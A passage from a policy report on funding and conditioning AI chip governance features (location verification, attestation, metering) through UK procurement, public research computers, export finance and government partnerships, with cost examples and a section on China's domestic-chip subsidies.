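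Aarne and colleagues propose an "advance *export* market commitment", a variant of the advance market commitment in which the government buys nothing. Instead, Commerce would promise better access to foreign markets to companies that build in specified security features. For example, it might agree not to extend export controls to more countries, or to look more favourably on sales to lower-risk customers in China. A chip designer would have to spend money years before it saw any benefit, so it would need to trust the promise. After the rule changes of November 2026, which cut off several Southeast Asian markets within days, it might want that promise written into a statute.

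### Britain's promise to buy new chips

Britain has made an advance market commitment for AI chips, which the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* raised from £100 million to £150 million in June 2026. The government will buy new kinds of chip for inference (running AI models after they have been trained) and install them in a £750 million public supercomputer. The first are due to go into service in early 2028, according to *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*, a notice from DSIT, Britain's technology ministry. The government hopes British companies will win the business, but the plan does not require it to buy from them, as Raconteur's *UK AI funding* points out.

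The published criteria are about speed. In *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the press release for the plan, the UK government promises to buy hardware that "outperforms current state-of-the-art hardware". Neither the plan nor the press release requires location verification, attestation or usage metering. The plan does mention using procurement to set "expectations for performance and security", so the detailed specification could contain security terms. But terms that protect the supercomputer from hackers would not necessarily let an outside party verify how anyone uses its chips.

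The plan has a separate £18 million programme for hardware security research, in areas such as memory security. It highlights CHERI, a British technology built into the processor that can eliminate whole classes of software vulnerability. CHERI could make the firmware behind a governance feature harder to hack, though it is not a governance feature itself.

Adding a governance condition would be fairly cheap. If each chip cost £30,000, the £150 million would buy 5,000 of them. A start-up that spent £10 million developing attestation from scratch would add £2,000 to the cost of each chip, or nearly 7%. If it could adapt an open design for £2 million, it would add £400, and the government could cover that for about 1% of the commitment. The condition would do little good in a government supercomputer, since nobody is likely to smuggle chips out of one, but it would matter if the start-up kept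 the feature in the chips it later sold to other customers.

The government planned to award the £150 million in summer 2026. It has set aside another £250 million to buy specialised chips for the same machine later, which gives it more time to write a governance requirement into the specification.

### Buyers who don't object to the price

All of these instruments make a feature cheaper, better or more likely to exist, but cost is rarely what stops a buyer who distrusts the feature or values being unmonitored. CSIS reports that American chip companies' primary concern is that foreign customers will come to see their products as tools of American regulation and buy elsewhere, "not the technical cost of implementation".

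CSIS offers two precedents. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have backed away from or reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter, partly because of concerns about US control through its embedded software. In the 1990s, the US government promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device to which it held the keys, and European and Asian companies responded by marketing alternatives. The F-35 is weak evidence because those countries also worried about rising costs and wanted more strategic independence. Clipper is a closer match for usage metering than for location checks. It gave the government a way to read private messages, while a location check, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses, reveals nothing about what a chip is computing. Metering reveals more, and a buyer may reasonably fear that a government that starts with location checks will ask for metering next.

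Lowering the price can achieve little, as the invented buyers from the earlier example of a $1,000 subsidy show. If public money covered the feature's $300 cost, the neocloud with secretive customers would still need $400 per chip to accept governed hardware, and the reseller with a client in China would still need $10,000.

Public money can do more to reduce distrust when it pays for scrutiny. The neocloud valued being unmonitored at $600, perhaps because it suspected that the feature would reveal its customers' work. If an open design, an independent certificate and an unclaimed prize persuaded it otherwise, that value might fall to $200. Since the neocloud also gains $200 from the feature, it would then accept the feature for free, without a rebate. None of this would influence the reseller, which refuses the feature because it understands exactly what it does.

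### One chip generation sooner

Early funding could still be worthwhile if it gets a hardware feature into chips sooner. Delaying location software by a year does little permanent harm, because operators can add it later. But a chip sold without a tamper-sensing mesh may stay in use for five years or more.

Chip designers currently have little reason to start work on stronger protections early. Under the June version of the Chip Security Act, Commerce might not require them until late 2030. Aarne and colleagues estimate that the leading companies would need 18 months to four years to build adequate tamper protection. If they waited for the rule before starting, the first protected chips would arrive between mid-2032 and late 2034. If a grant got them started in January 2027, the chips would be ready by the end of 2030 even on the slower estimate. According to Ansari, they would then take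 about four more years to become widespread. Ansari also warns that hardware governance depends on a few companies dominating chip manufacturing, which may not last. O'Gara and colleagues also argue for starting research early, because a government that waits until it needs a feature will have to wait years longer to get it.

Suppose a designer releases a new generation every year and sells 5 million chips of each. If a $200 million grant gets the feature into one extra generation, the government pays $40 for each chip that carries it. If the grant has only a one-in-five chance of doing so, the expected cost is $200 per chip. If a later rule or subsidy got operators to switch the feature on in only 5% of these chips, the grant's expected cost would be $4,000 per governed chip, plus the cost of the later programme. The flat subsidy in the earlier example of a million-chip market cost $19,000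 per additional governed chip.

The weak point is the one-in-five chance. For a company that sells 5 million chips at $40,000 each, $200 million is a thousandth of its revenue, so a lack of money is probably not holding it back. Designers also have commercial reasons to build such features. O'Gara and colleagues note that monitoring could help a company enforce its own terms of service, for example against customers who link cheap gaming GPUs together to train AI models. A grant could easily pay for work that Nvidia would have done anyway, as it did with its location software.

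Moving early also risks building in mistakes. A designer can patch firmware, but a flaw in the circuit will be in every chip of that generation. CSIS makes a similar point about deadlines, noting that major design changes usually take two to three years to validate. A government could limit the damage by first funding casings, open designs and attacks on existing chips. It would pay a designer to put the result into a new generation only after it had survived those attacks.

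## Access to publicly funded research computers

Governments also buy AI chips for public research computers, which researchers, start-ups and public bodies can use free or cheaply. A government could require whoever buys and runs these computers to use governed hardware. It could also require users to accept monitoring of their work and to use governed chips for any computing they do elsewhere.

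The machine rule is easy to enforce but would do little against smuggling, as with Britain's planned supercomputer. The rule about chips elsewhere could cover hardware the government doesn't own, but most users of public machines have very little of their own.

### Five programmes

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is built around Isambard-AI, a University of Bristol machine with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a GPU with a general-purpose processor. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* sets a target of expanding the programme twentyfold by 2030. A second machine, Zenith in Cambridge, became available in October 2026. Cambridge built it with AMD and Dell, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* by UKRI, the national research funder. A governance condition for the whole programme would therefore have to work on chips from more than one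 designer.

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) mostly coordinates computers that others own. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is now paying $35 million over five years for a centre in San Diego to run it. According to NSF, more than 25 private partners take part. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* lists hardware ranging from Nvidia's H100 to specialised chips from Cerebras and Groq. Each provider would have to agree to a governance condition, and a company that contributes computing time could withdraw that time instead.

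The US Energy Department's machines are much larger. Plans announced in October 2025 included Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, about 18 times as many chips as Isambard-AI has. The European Union's planned gigafactories would each have about 100,000 advanced chips.

India's government owns few of the chips it subsidises. It lists private cloud companies' GPUs on a public portal and pays up to 40% of the cost for approved users. A rule that the portal accept only governed hardware would reach further than a similar rule in Britain, because the companies that would have to comply also rent chips to commercial customers. They would have to switch on the governance features, though they might do so only for the chips they listed.

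| Programme | Hardware | Main users | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Research Resource | Isambard-AI and Zenith, plus some commercial cloud capacity | Academics and small companies | Free, in competitive awards of GPU hours |
| US NAIRR | Machines and cloud services from many providers | Academics, non-profits, and start-ups with federal grants | Free, usually for 12 months; each provider can add its own rules |
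| US Energy Department | Laboratory supercomputers, including Solstice | Scientists and industry partners | Competitive proposals and laboratory user agreements |
| EU AI factories | 19 sites chosen by October 2025 | Researchers, start-ups and small companies | Free or subsidised |
| India's GPU scheme | More than 38,000 GPUs by late 2025 | Start-ups, researchers and public bodies | Subsidised hourly rental |

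None of the five is known to require a governance feature. For example, the main text of the University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI covers research use, passwords, data protection, sanctions and export controls, but sets no requirements for the chips in the machine or for any chips that users have elsewhere.

### From application to first job

Britain's Gateway route, which offers up to 10,000 GPU hours for use within three months, shows where each rule would take effect. A researcher names the team and describes the project in an application on a web portal. An official briefly reviews the application and places it in one of three tiers. If there isn't enough computing time for everyone, a partly random draw decides who gets it. Successful applicants can expect access about a month after applying. They accept UKRI's terms by logging in, and Bristol's by clicking to accept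 them.

A machine rule would not appear in this process, because it takes effect years earlier, when officials write the computer's specification. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) for the £750 million supercomputer lists two security certifications, access control, security monitoring and incident plans among the criteria for a host, but no governance feature. DSIT will also set the new machine's access policy, so it could write both the machine rule and the user rules.

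Monitoring would start with the first job, and Isambard-AI's users have already agreed to much of it. Bristol can halt a program, ask users for information to verify compliance, and share project details with the government. Users may send and receive data only from locations that Bristol or UKRI has approved, so the terms already include a location rule, though it covers data rather than chips. Usage metering would add a record that doesn't depend on the user's honesty or Bristol's own logs. Bristol could add metering fairly easily because its terms let it make reasonable changes by posting a new version, whereas Commerce needs a chipmaker's consent to amend a signed factory grant.

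The rule about chips elsewhere would begin as a declaration in the application. Applicants already answer due-diligence questions and vouch for their answers. But a researcher who rents GPUs can't switch on the chips' governance features, and may not find a cloud company that has. Nvidia provides attestation through confidential computing, a mode that also encrypts data moving to and from the GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that only Microsoft's and Google's clouds had H100s in production with this mode enabled. A university that required attestation at the time would have limited its researchers to those two suppliers, though the choice has probably widened since.

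UKRI would also have little leverage over users once their three months ended. It could refuse their next application, but repeat users already can't count on getting more time, because UKRI gives priority to applicants who have never used the machines.

### Users with few chips elsewhere

The largest recent British awards came from the UK government's *AI open access call*, which offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours per project. The largest award would keep about 320 chips running continuously for six months. Meta reported using 30.8 million GPU hours, 22 times that award, to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, a now-old model from 2024. A Gateway award would keep fewer than five chips busy for three months.

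The companies that train the most capable models have little reason to apply for time on public computers, because they own data centres or rent them on long contracts. Bristol's terms also bar commercial use and require users to share useful results with the public, which a company training its flagship model would not accept.

The selection criteria also favour applicants who have little computing of their own. The UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) planned to give about 20 small companies up to £400,000 each in credits with commercial cloud providers. It scored applicants partly on what difference the support would make. This avoids paying for work that would happen anyway, but it also means that a rule about recipients' other chips would mostly apply to people who have hardly any.

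Some recipients could become more important to a regulator. Sovereign AI is a British government programme that invests in AI companies and offers them time on the public machines. Its *Strategic Assets* includes next-generation models and dual-use systems (those with both civilian and military uses) among the programme's priorities. A regulator would learn more from metering these companies' work than from metering a biology department's.

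Whether a user would accept the rule about chips elsewhere depends on how many of those chips it uses. If renting a GPU costs $3 an hour, an award of 20,000 hours is worth $60,000. A start-up that also rents 100,000 hours a year from a neocloud would accept the rule if governed chips cost 10 cents an hour more, since complying would cost it $10,000. It would refuse if they cost $1 an hour more. An AI developer that rents 10 million hours would refuse if they cost one cent an hour more. The rule therefore keeps small users but drives away the larger ones that a regulator would most want to reach.

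A start-up that left could rent from a neocloud or use the free credits that hyperscalers offer to win new customers. A NAIRR user could ask for a different provider's machine. An academic without a computing budget would probably train a smaller model or run fewer experiments. In that case, the rule would reduce research without adding any governed chips.

### Trials so far

Public research computers may be more useful for testing governance features than for imposing them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, quoted by Newsroom America, calls chip tracking "untested", which is partly fair. No public research computer is known to have hosted a published trial of location verification or of attestation for governance. The closest published trials used a few rented chips.

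In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested a way to identify a chip even if somebody has stolen its secret key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model. The test makes a chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip. The server sends a new random number each time to vary the race, so a smuggler can't replay an old answer.

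Tee and Happel ran the test 480 times on 24 H200 GPUs, which they rented through a commercial cloud. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better match from two runs was correct every time. They call for larger and longer tests because the pattern might change as a chip ages, heats up or is moved.

Timing is a harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while the round trip between Singapore and Shanghai in the earlier example takes at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler who made the computation just 1.3% faster could hide the entire round trip. Tee and Happel recognise that a cheat might optimise the function or overclock the chip (run it above its normal speed), and say that ruling this out would take repeated attempts to break the method.

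*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) combined a different fingerprint with network timing from 167 measurement points. It placed one older GPU within 270 kilometres of its declared site and a newer one within 44. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that location checks can be accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. A margin of 270 kilometres could not distinguish Isambard-AI in Bristol from Zenith in Cambridge, about 200 kilometres away, but it would be enough to tell Kuala Lumpur from Shanghai.

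The slowdown from attestation is also uncertain at scale. In a laboratory test, *EnclaveX* (2026) measured a complete attestation at about 1.2 seconds, which hardly matters for a job that runs for hours. Confidential computing slows the job throughout, which *Confidential LLM Inference* attributes mainly to encrypted transfers between the GPU and the main processor and to a delay each time the GPU starts a new task. H100s don't encrypt the direct links between GPUs, so secure traffic has to go through the main processor, which would probably slow a large training run. Blackwell chips do encrypt those links, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

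### What a public machine could measure

A public operator knows where its chips are and has no reason to cheat, so nearly every failed check would be a false alarm. If 1.2% of daily checks failed on Isambard-AI, as in Tee and Happel's single runs, its staff would have to investigate about 65 false alarms a day. A month of daily checks would produce more than 163,000 results. If all of them were passes and independent of each other, the true failure rate would very likely be below 0.002%. In practice, a few faulty chips might account for most failures, which would also be useful to know.

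The operator could measure how much the features slow the chips by assigning jobs at random to chips with the features on or off. Even a small slowdown would matter to users. Isambard-AI can supply at most about 48 million GPU hours a year, so a 1% loss would equal the computing time in 48 full Gateway awards. In a trial on a tenth of the machine, the same slowdown would use up about five awards' worth.

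Not every machine could run every test. Nvidia's confidential mode also needs a main processor with its own protected area, so Bristol would first have to check whether the processor in its GH200 chips qualifies. Bristol might find it easier to start a trial of location software or fingerprinting.

An honest operator can't show how often a feature would catch a smuggler, but it could test the feature by staging attacks. Engineers in Cambridge could try to answer checks meant for chips in Bristol, or take retired chips apart to extract their keys. Universities could also host some of the trusted servers, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes putting in or near the main data-centre hubs. Foreign operators might trust a university's server more than one run by the US government.

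Nvidia can collect far more data than any university, since its software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. But a company has little reason to publish results that make its product look unreliable. A public operator could publish such results if its purchase contract allowed it. A trial that began on an existing machine in early 2027 could also supply figures for the cost report that the Chip Security Act would require by July of that year.

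### A first customer with limited influence

American weapons laboratories already help new chipmakers show that their processors work. Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico has been testing processors from NextSilicon, an Israeli start-up. The processors passed a set of general supercomputing tests in 2026, which led to a decision on whether to try them on problems closer to the laboratory's nuclear work, according to Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers*. A laboratory could add tests of governance features to such a sequence. Passing would give a start-up evidence to show other customers.

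The same case suggests that public laboratories have little influence over the largest designers. Sandia turned to newcomers partly because it worried about the supply of chips suited to high-precision arithmetic, which simulations need and AI mostly doesn't. Nvidia says it remains committed to scientific computing, but by some measures its forthcoming Rubin chips are worse at this arithmetic. If weapons laboratories can't get Nvidia to put their needs first, a university is unlikely to persuade it to add a tamper-sensing mesh to its chips.

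In the earlier example of a designer selling a million chips a year, the feature paid off only if buyers who insisted on it made up at least 3.2% of sales. An order the size of Isambard-AI's would be about 0.5% of sales. One the size of Solstice's would be enough, at 10%, but only if the Energy Department were willing to buy elsewhere or go without.

### Pilots in hospitals and schools

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes extending testing beyond research computers through public-service pilots in poorer countries, funded by development banks, bilateral agreements or special funds. Adoption would be voluntary at first and limited to new generations of chips, with public audits to build trust. Regional bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN would verify attestations, so that rich countries would not do all the checking.

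The paper suggests three initial rules for governed chips. The chips would keep signed records of training runs above a set size, tie the most capable models to approved installations to prevent copying, and check in regularly. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some capability but keep running.

Local verification could make governed chips more acceptable to governments that distrust American control, but a trial in Bristol could not show this effect. The paper also gives no budget, number of chips or measure of success for the pilots. Health and farm-advice services would mostly run models that others had trained, so they would rarely trigger the rule about training runs.

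Research computers are a safer place than hospitals to start using governed AI hardware. If a faulty check-in slows a physics simulation, the researcher can run it again the next day, but the same fault in a hospital could delay a diagnosis. A government could require a feature to run for a year on a public research computer, with a published false-alarm rate, before paying to install it in a health service.

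## Computing partnerships between governments

Most users of public research computers have few other chips, while agreements between governments can involve far more hardware. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, enough power for more than two million AI chips.

An export licence lets a seller ship chips, but it doesn't help the buyer pay for them or run them. A sovereign compute partnership, in which governments jointly finance, host or guarantee AI computing capacity, can offer more:

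- Loans and guarantees. With a guarantee, a public agency promises to repay a bank if the borrower doesn't, so the bank charges less interest.
- Joint investment. The EU's supercomputing body paid half the cost of LUMI, a machine in Finland, and gets half the computing time. The participating countries divide the rest in proportion to what they paid.
- Reserved capacity. A government commits to renting part of a data centre for several years, and the operator can borrow against that income.
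- Energy and land. The host speeds up permits, supplies a site or guarantees a grid connection.

A partner that refused a governance condition would lose this help but could still apply for a licence. The most it could lose because of the condition is therefore the value it places on the help.

### From negotiation to inspection

The Export-Import Bank (EXIM) is a US federal agency that finances foreign purchases of American goods. Suppose it lends a foreign data-centre company $1 billion to buy 25,000 AI chips at $40,000 each. In return, the company must accept usage metering and unannounced inspections.

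Before signing, the two sides would agree on which firmware versions qualify, who receives the reports and how many reports a chip may miss. The borrower's government would have to let the inspectors in, and the Commerce Department would have to approve the export. Alper and Nellis, in *Trump administration seeks to supercharge US AI exports with billions in financing*, describe an EXIM plan under which Commerce must approve licences for advanced chips before the bank concludes a deal.

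During construction, the lender pays in stages as its engineers confirm progress. The milestones in American factory grants are based on buildings and equipment. In an AI data centre, most of the money goes on the chips, so a lender can hold most of it back until an auditor has received a signed report from each installed chip. The auditor can enter each chip's serial number in a register at the same time.

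The loan agreement continues to bind the borrower after the data centre opens. If reports stop, the lender could raise the interest rate by one percentage point until they resume. That would cost the borrower $10 million a year, or $400 per chip. The neocloud in the earlier example gained $400 per chip in total by switching a feature off, so one year at the higher rate would cancel that gain.

Early repayment is harder to deal with, because once the data centre has paying customers, the company may be able to borrow from a commercial bank, repay EXIM and escape the condition. A separate contract could keep the governance duties in force for five years whatever happens to the loan. As a lender, EXIM also has reason to be lenient about breaches, because a borrower that has to close its data centre may never repay. Commerce would therefore be a better judge of breaches.

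### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to promote complete packages of American AI technology abroad. Consortia of companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department, which had renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence", designated the first 33 consortia on 16 November. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead these consortia, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026).

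The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) offers designated consortia introductions to foreign governments, priority review of export licence applications and priority referrals to federal lenders. Designation does not come with funding of its own or guarantee a licence, loan or customer.

Most of the published conditions concern who supplies the package. A consortium may not include members, subcontractors or local partners from countries of concern, such as China. It should normally show that American content makes up at least 51% of the hardware's value. It must also describe how it will secure its software and models, and Commerce considers whether those measures fit American cybersecurity standards or comparable ones. These measures protect a data centre from intruders, but the call includes no governance features,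 so a consortium could meet its conditions with ungoverned hardware.

Commerce could add a governance condition without new legislation, since it selects packages by national interest and already weighs the risks posed by end users. Its best opportunity is a second application route that opened on 30 November. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, explains that companies can use this route to apply for single deals without offering a complete package. The first 33 consortia did not have to name a buyer, but each application through the new route concerns a particular deal, so Commerce could require reports and inspections at a particular data centre.

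However, companies may not give up much for designation. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to treat the programme as economic statecraft, not as a way to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Commerce's call favours markets where American support could sway a buyer who is also considering technology from a country of concern. But Microsoft already sells cloud services around the world and would lose little by leaving the programme. Priority licence review is probably worth more to companies without American headquarters, because the November rules did not exempt them from the new licence requirements in Southeast Asia.

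### The public lenders

EXIM's proposed ExportAI Initiative would offer insurance and loan guarantees for medium-term deals, and direct loans and guarantees for long-term ones. The bank's board had not yet voted on the plan when Alper and Nellis wrote about it.

EXIM is small relative to this market. Its loans, guarantees and other commitments came to $34.8 billion in the 2025 financial year, according to The National's *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (2026). One gigawatt of AI data centres costs about $50 billion by common industry estimates, so the bank's entire portfolio would cover less than a fifth of the cost of the Abu Dhabi campus.

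There is some evidence that export finance changes what foreign buyers do. The National cites a 2024 Stanford study which found that global sales of American companies that relied on EXIM fell by 18% from 2015 to 2019. For most of that period, the bank could not approve large deals. AI chips may be different, because in a shortage Nvidia can sell them to other buyers.

EXIM's authority expires on 31 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. When Congress last renewed it, in 2019, it told the bank to devote at least 20% of its portfolio to AI and nine other strategic sectors. Congress could use the next renewal to require governed hardware in AI deals. Such a condition would be in statute, and only the statutory terms of Intel's grant survived its renegotiation.

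Export loans also avoid a legal problem with paying factories for each governed chip they export. World trade rules prohibit those payments but exempt export loans that follow internationally agreed minimum interest rates.

The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which invests mainly in poorer countries, can also buy shares in companies. In September 2026 it approved more than $8 billion of projects, including financing for Vodafone Ukraine's network and an equity investment in WIOCC, an African digital infrastructure company, according to ANI's *US International Development Finance Corporation announces more than $8 bn in investments*. Holding shares could let DFC keep its influence over a company after a loan would have been repaid.

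### The Gulf and other published deals

In the Gulf, the partner provides most of the money. The UAE supplies the land and energy for its campus, and it promised in 2025 to finance American data centres at least as large as its own. It needs Washington's permission to buy the chips.

A July rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) made it easier to get permission to receive advanced chips in the UAE by giving the country "enhanced favorable treatment". UAE government agencies and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, can receive the chips there without a licence if every end user is also on the approved list. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and Core42, its cloud business, received approval for only 270 days. To stay on the list, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply again.

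Their approval runs out on 6 April 2027, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. BIS could ask G42 for usage metering then, because it assesses applicants partly on their ability to comply with the rules and their record of compliance. Approval also doesn't override controls on particular uses, so the November limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies still applies to G42.

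According to Holland & Knight, the November rule also removed the Data Center Validated End-User authorisation, which resembled a governance bargain. BIS had created it in 2024 to give advance approval to foreign data centres that met security requirements and accepted on-site reviews.

Saudi Arabia's main buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. In November 2025 Commerce authorised Humain and G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. In July 2026 EXIM and the fund signed a framework for up to $15 billion of long-term finance. It covers eligible companies in the fund's portfolio, and it is unclear how much might go to AI chips.

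| Agreement | Published security terms | Reported or undisclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American AI Exports Program | No partners from countries of concern; cybersecurity in line with American or comparable standards | Terms of individual deals |
| UAE | Licence-free chips only if all end users are approved | Press reports in 2025 of up to 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 |
| Saudi Arabia | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" for Humain | What those requirements are |
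| EU–US joint statement, August 2025 | EU plans to align its technology security requirements with American ones | How it would do so |
| US memoranda with Britain and Japan, autumn 2025 | Non-binding plans to cooperate on AI and protect sensitive technology | Any terms for particular data centres |

No published term in these agreements is known to mention location verification, attestation or usage metering, though the confidential licence conditions might. The European statement comes closest to trading chips for security. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, and the United States agreed to try to ease those exports once the security requirements were in place.

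American officials have focused more on counting hardware. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that anyone could check on the Gulf's chips by visiting a data centre and counting the server racks, which are too heavy to carry off unnoticed. A count would reveal missing racks, but not who is renting the ones still there.

### The same loan to a richer and a poorer partner

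Suppose EXIM offers each of two partners a $1 billion loan at 5% interest, paid annually, with the principal due after five years. The richer partner, backed by a sovereign wealth fund, could borrow from commercial lenders at 5.5%, while the poorer one would have to pay them 10%.

| | Richer partner | Poorer partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial interest rate | 5.5% | 10% |
| Interest saved each year | $5 million | $50 million |
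| Value today of five years' savings | $21 million | $190 million |
| Value per chip | About $850 | About $7,600 |

If usage metering and inspections create a shortfall of $3,000 per chip for both partners, the poorer one accepts EXIM's 5% loan and the richer one borrows elsewhere. EXIM would have to cut its rate to about 3.7% to win over the richer partner, but the international minimum rate for export credits would probably rule that out. The poorer partner would still accept at 8%, so 5% is a far better rate than EXIM needs to offer it.

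The difference has a cost. Commercial banks charge the poorer partner 10% because it may not repay, and EXIM would take over that risk.

Saudi Arabia may fall between the two. Its fund manages more than $900 billion, but the government has been running deficits and borrowing heavily, so cheap dollar loans may matter more there than in Abu Dhabi.

Some poorer partners could not borrow the money elsewhere at any interest rate. For them, the loan would pay for a data centre that would otherwise not exist. Its chips would be governed, but they would not replace any ungoverned ones, and they would add 25,000 chips that someone could try to divert.

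### What the partner could do instead

Gulf buyers can turn down the public money and apply for a licence. For others, renting computing power may be the easiest alternative. Research cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* found that only 39 countries had public cloud regions in 2024, and only 30 of those countries had regions with GPUs. Most governments that rent therefore use chips in another country and have to send their data there. This helps an anti-diversion programme, because there are no chips in the partner's country to smuggle.

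A partner government could also wait, since next year's chips will do more for the same money and a new administration might drop the condition. But if it wants its hospitals and companies to use AI now, waiting would set them back a year.

Chinese hardware is the alternative that most worries the US government. Huawei's chips carry no American governance features, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has released a model tailored to them, so a buyer could get both the chips and a model to run on them. How many chips Huawei can export depends on Chinese demand. A partner government that also wants Nvidia chips has to consider the American warning about using Huawei's.

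CSIS expects that designers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could also win customers by presenting themselves as neutral. None of them yet sells data-centre AI chips in volumes close to Nvidia's, and the November foundry rule has made it harder for Israeli designers to get their chips made.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access pushes users towards smuggled chips and offshore providers unless they have a governed alternative, such as subsidised, monitored cloud computing. It concedes that people who want to avoid oversight would still go elsewhere. On this view, a partnership's main benefit is to keep ordinary users where somebody can audit them.

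### Sovereignty and the verification data

A government that has paid billions for chips may reasonably object if another country can decide whether they work. The November rules gave such governments another reason to worry, because Washington imposed new licence requirements on four Southeast Asian countries within days of announcing them. But a country that refused governance features would still depend on foreign suppliers. In July 2025, after the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, Microsoft suspended its services to the company without using any feature in a chip. It restored them after Nayara went to court.

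Some governments want information about their local data centres for themselves. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Signed reports from the chips would help Malaysian officials check those disclosures.

The host country can also make location checks more accurate by running a server closer to the chips. In the earlier example, a reply that reached Singapore in 5 milliseconds showed only that a chip was within 500 kilometres. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 1 millisecond, the chip is within 100 kilometres of it. A host that was helping smugglers could falsify its server's results, so the United States would still need the server in Singapore, where a slow reply would expose a chip that was really in Shanghai.

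The two governments could divide the usage-metering data. The host might keep the full records, which could reveal what customers are doing, while the United States learned only whether each chip had reported and whether any job exceeded an agreed size. Reports that the host withheld should count as missing. Firmware changes could require signatures from both governments, so that neither could secretly add an off switch. The host could then block an urgent security fix, so the agreement would need a deadline after which the chip designer could release it anyway.

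Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency since 1991. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes a worldwide body for AI, similar in role to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Two countries could follow the Argentine-Brazilian precedent and set up joint inspections of a few data centres much sooner than a worldwide body could be established.

### Finance through development banks

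Governments that distrust a condition from Washington might accept it from a development bank they partly own. These banks already attach environmental and procurement terms to their loans and send staff to check on projects.

In September 2026 the U.S. International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) agreed to share the risk on trade guarantees from the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private business, but only on guarantees for American exports. DFC could similarly limit its backing to guarantees for purchases of governed chips.

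Getting a whole bank to adopt the condition would be harder. China is a major shareholder in the World Bank, and the bank's borrowers usually have to invite competing bids. The condition would have to describe what the feature does without favouring an American supplier, and Huawei could qualify if it built the feature. Anyone trying to verify an international agreement might welcome that, but Congress would probably object to American money helping to pay for Huawei's chips.

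### What is left to buy

Nvidia already requires neoclouds outside the United States to use location software, and the Chip Security Act would legally require checks on exported chips. Paying the same companies for location checks through a partnership would therefore achieve almost nothing that wouldn't happen anyway. The partnership could still pay for local inspection, checks on existing chips and stronger features.

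Local inspection is cheap, since ten inspectors at $100,000 a year each would cost $40 per chip annually at the 25,000-chip data centre. CSIS recommends stationing more American enforcement staff abroad and sharing data with customs authorities in places such as the UAE and Malaysia. A partnership could also have inspectors from the host country visit at random, which the Act would not require.

Chips already installed in a foreign data centre would probably fall outside the Act unless their owner moved them. Nvidia's requirement, as announced, does not cover AMD's chips or those that universities and government agencies run themselves. If the borrower's government had 10,000 older chips at ten such sites, connecting them for location checks would cost $2 million at the earlier figure of $200,000 per site, or $80 for each of the 25,000 new chips. A lender could make connecting the older chips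 a term of the loan if they can produce attestations.

A loan can require stronger features only once the chip designer offers them. A loan signed in 2027 could require attestation immediately and usage metering once it was on sale, but tamper evidence would have to wait for a later purchase. An order for 25,000 chips is also too small to get a new feature built if the designer needs about 32,000 sales that depend on it, as in the earlier example. The Gulf's reported purchases would be many times larger, but Gulf buyers are the least likely to be persuaded by a cheap loan.

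## China's subsidies for domestic chips and the price of smuggled ones

Large buyers in China would not be offered the cheap American loans that Gulf buyers might consider, and their own government already pays them to avoid American chips. Since 2025, Beijing and several provinces have tied cheap electricity and public construction money to the use of Chinese-designed chips. The results are therefore useful evidence of what it takes to get large buyers to use chips other than the ones they prefer.

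### Cheap power, vouchers and a ban

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that ran on domestic chips. Data centres running on Nvidia's chips did not qualify. The discounts followed complaints from technology companies whose power bills had risen when officials pushed them towards domestic chips. People in the industry told the paper that Chinese chips needed 30 to 50% more electricity to do the same work as Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip made for the Chinese market.

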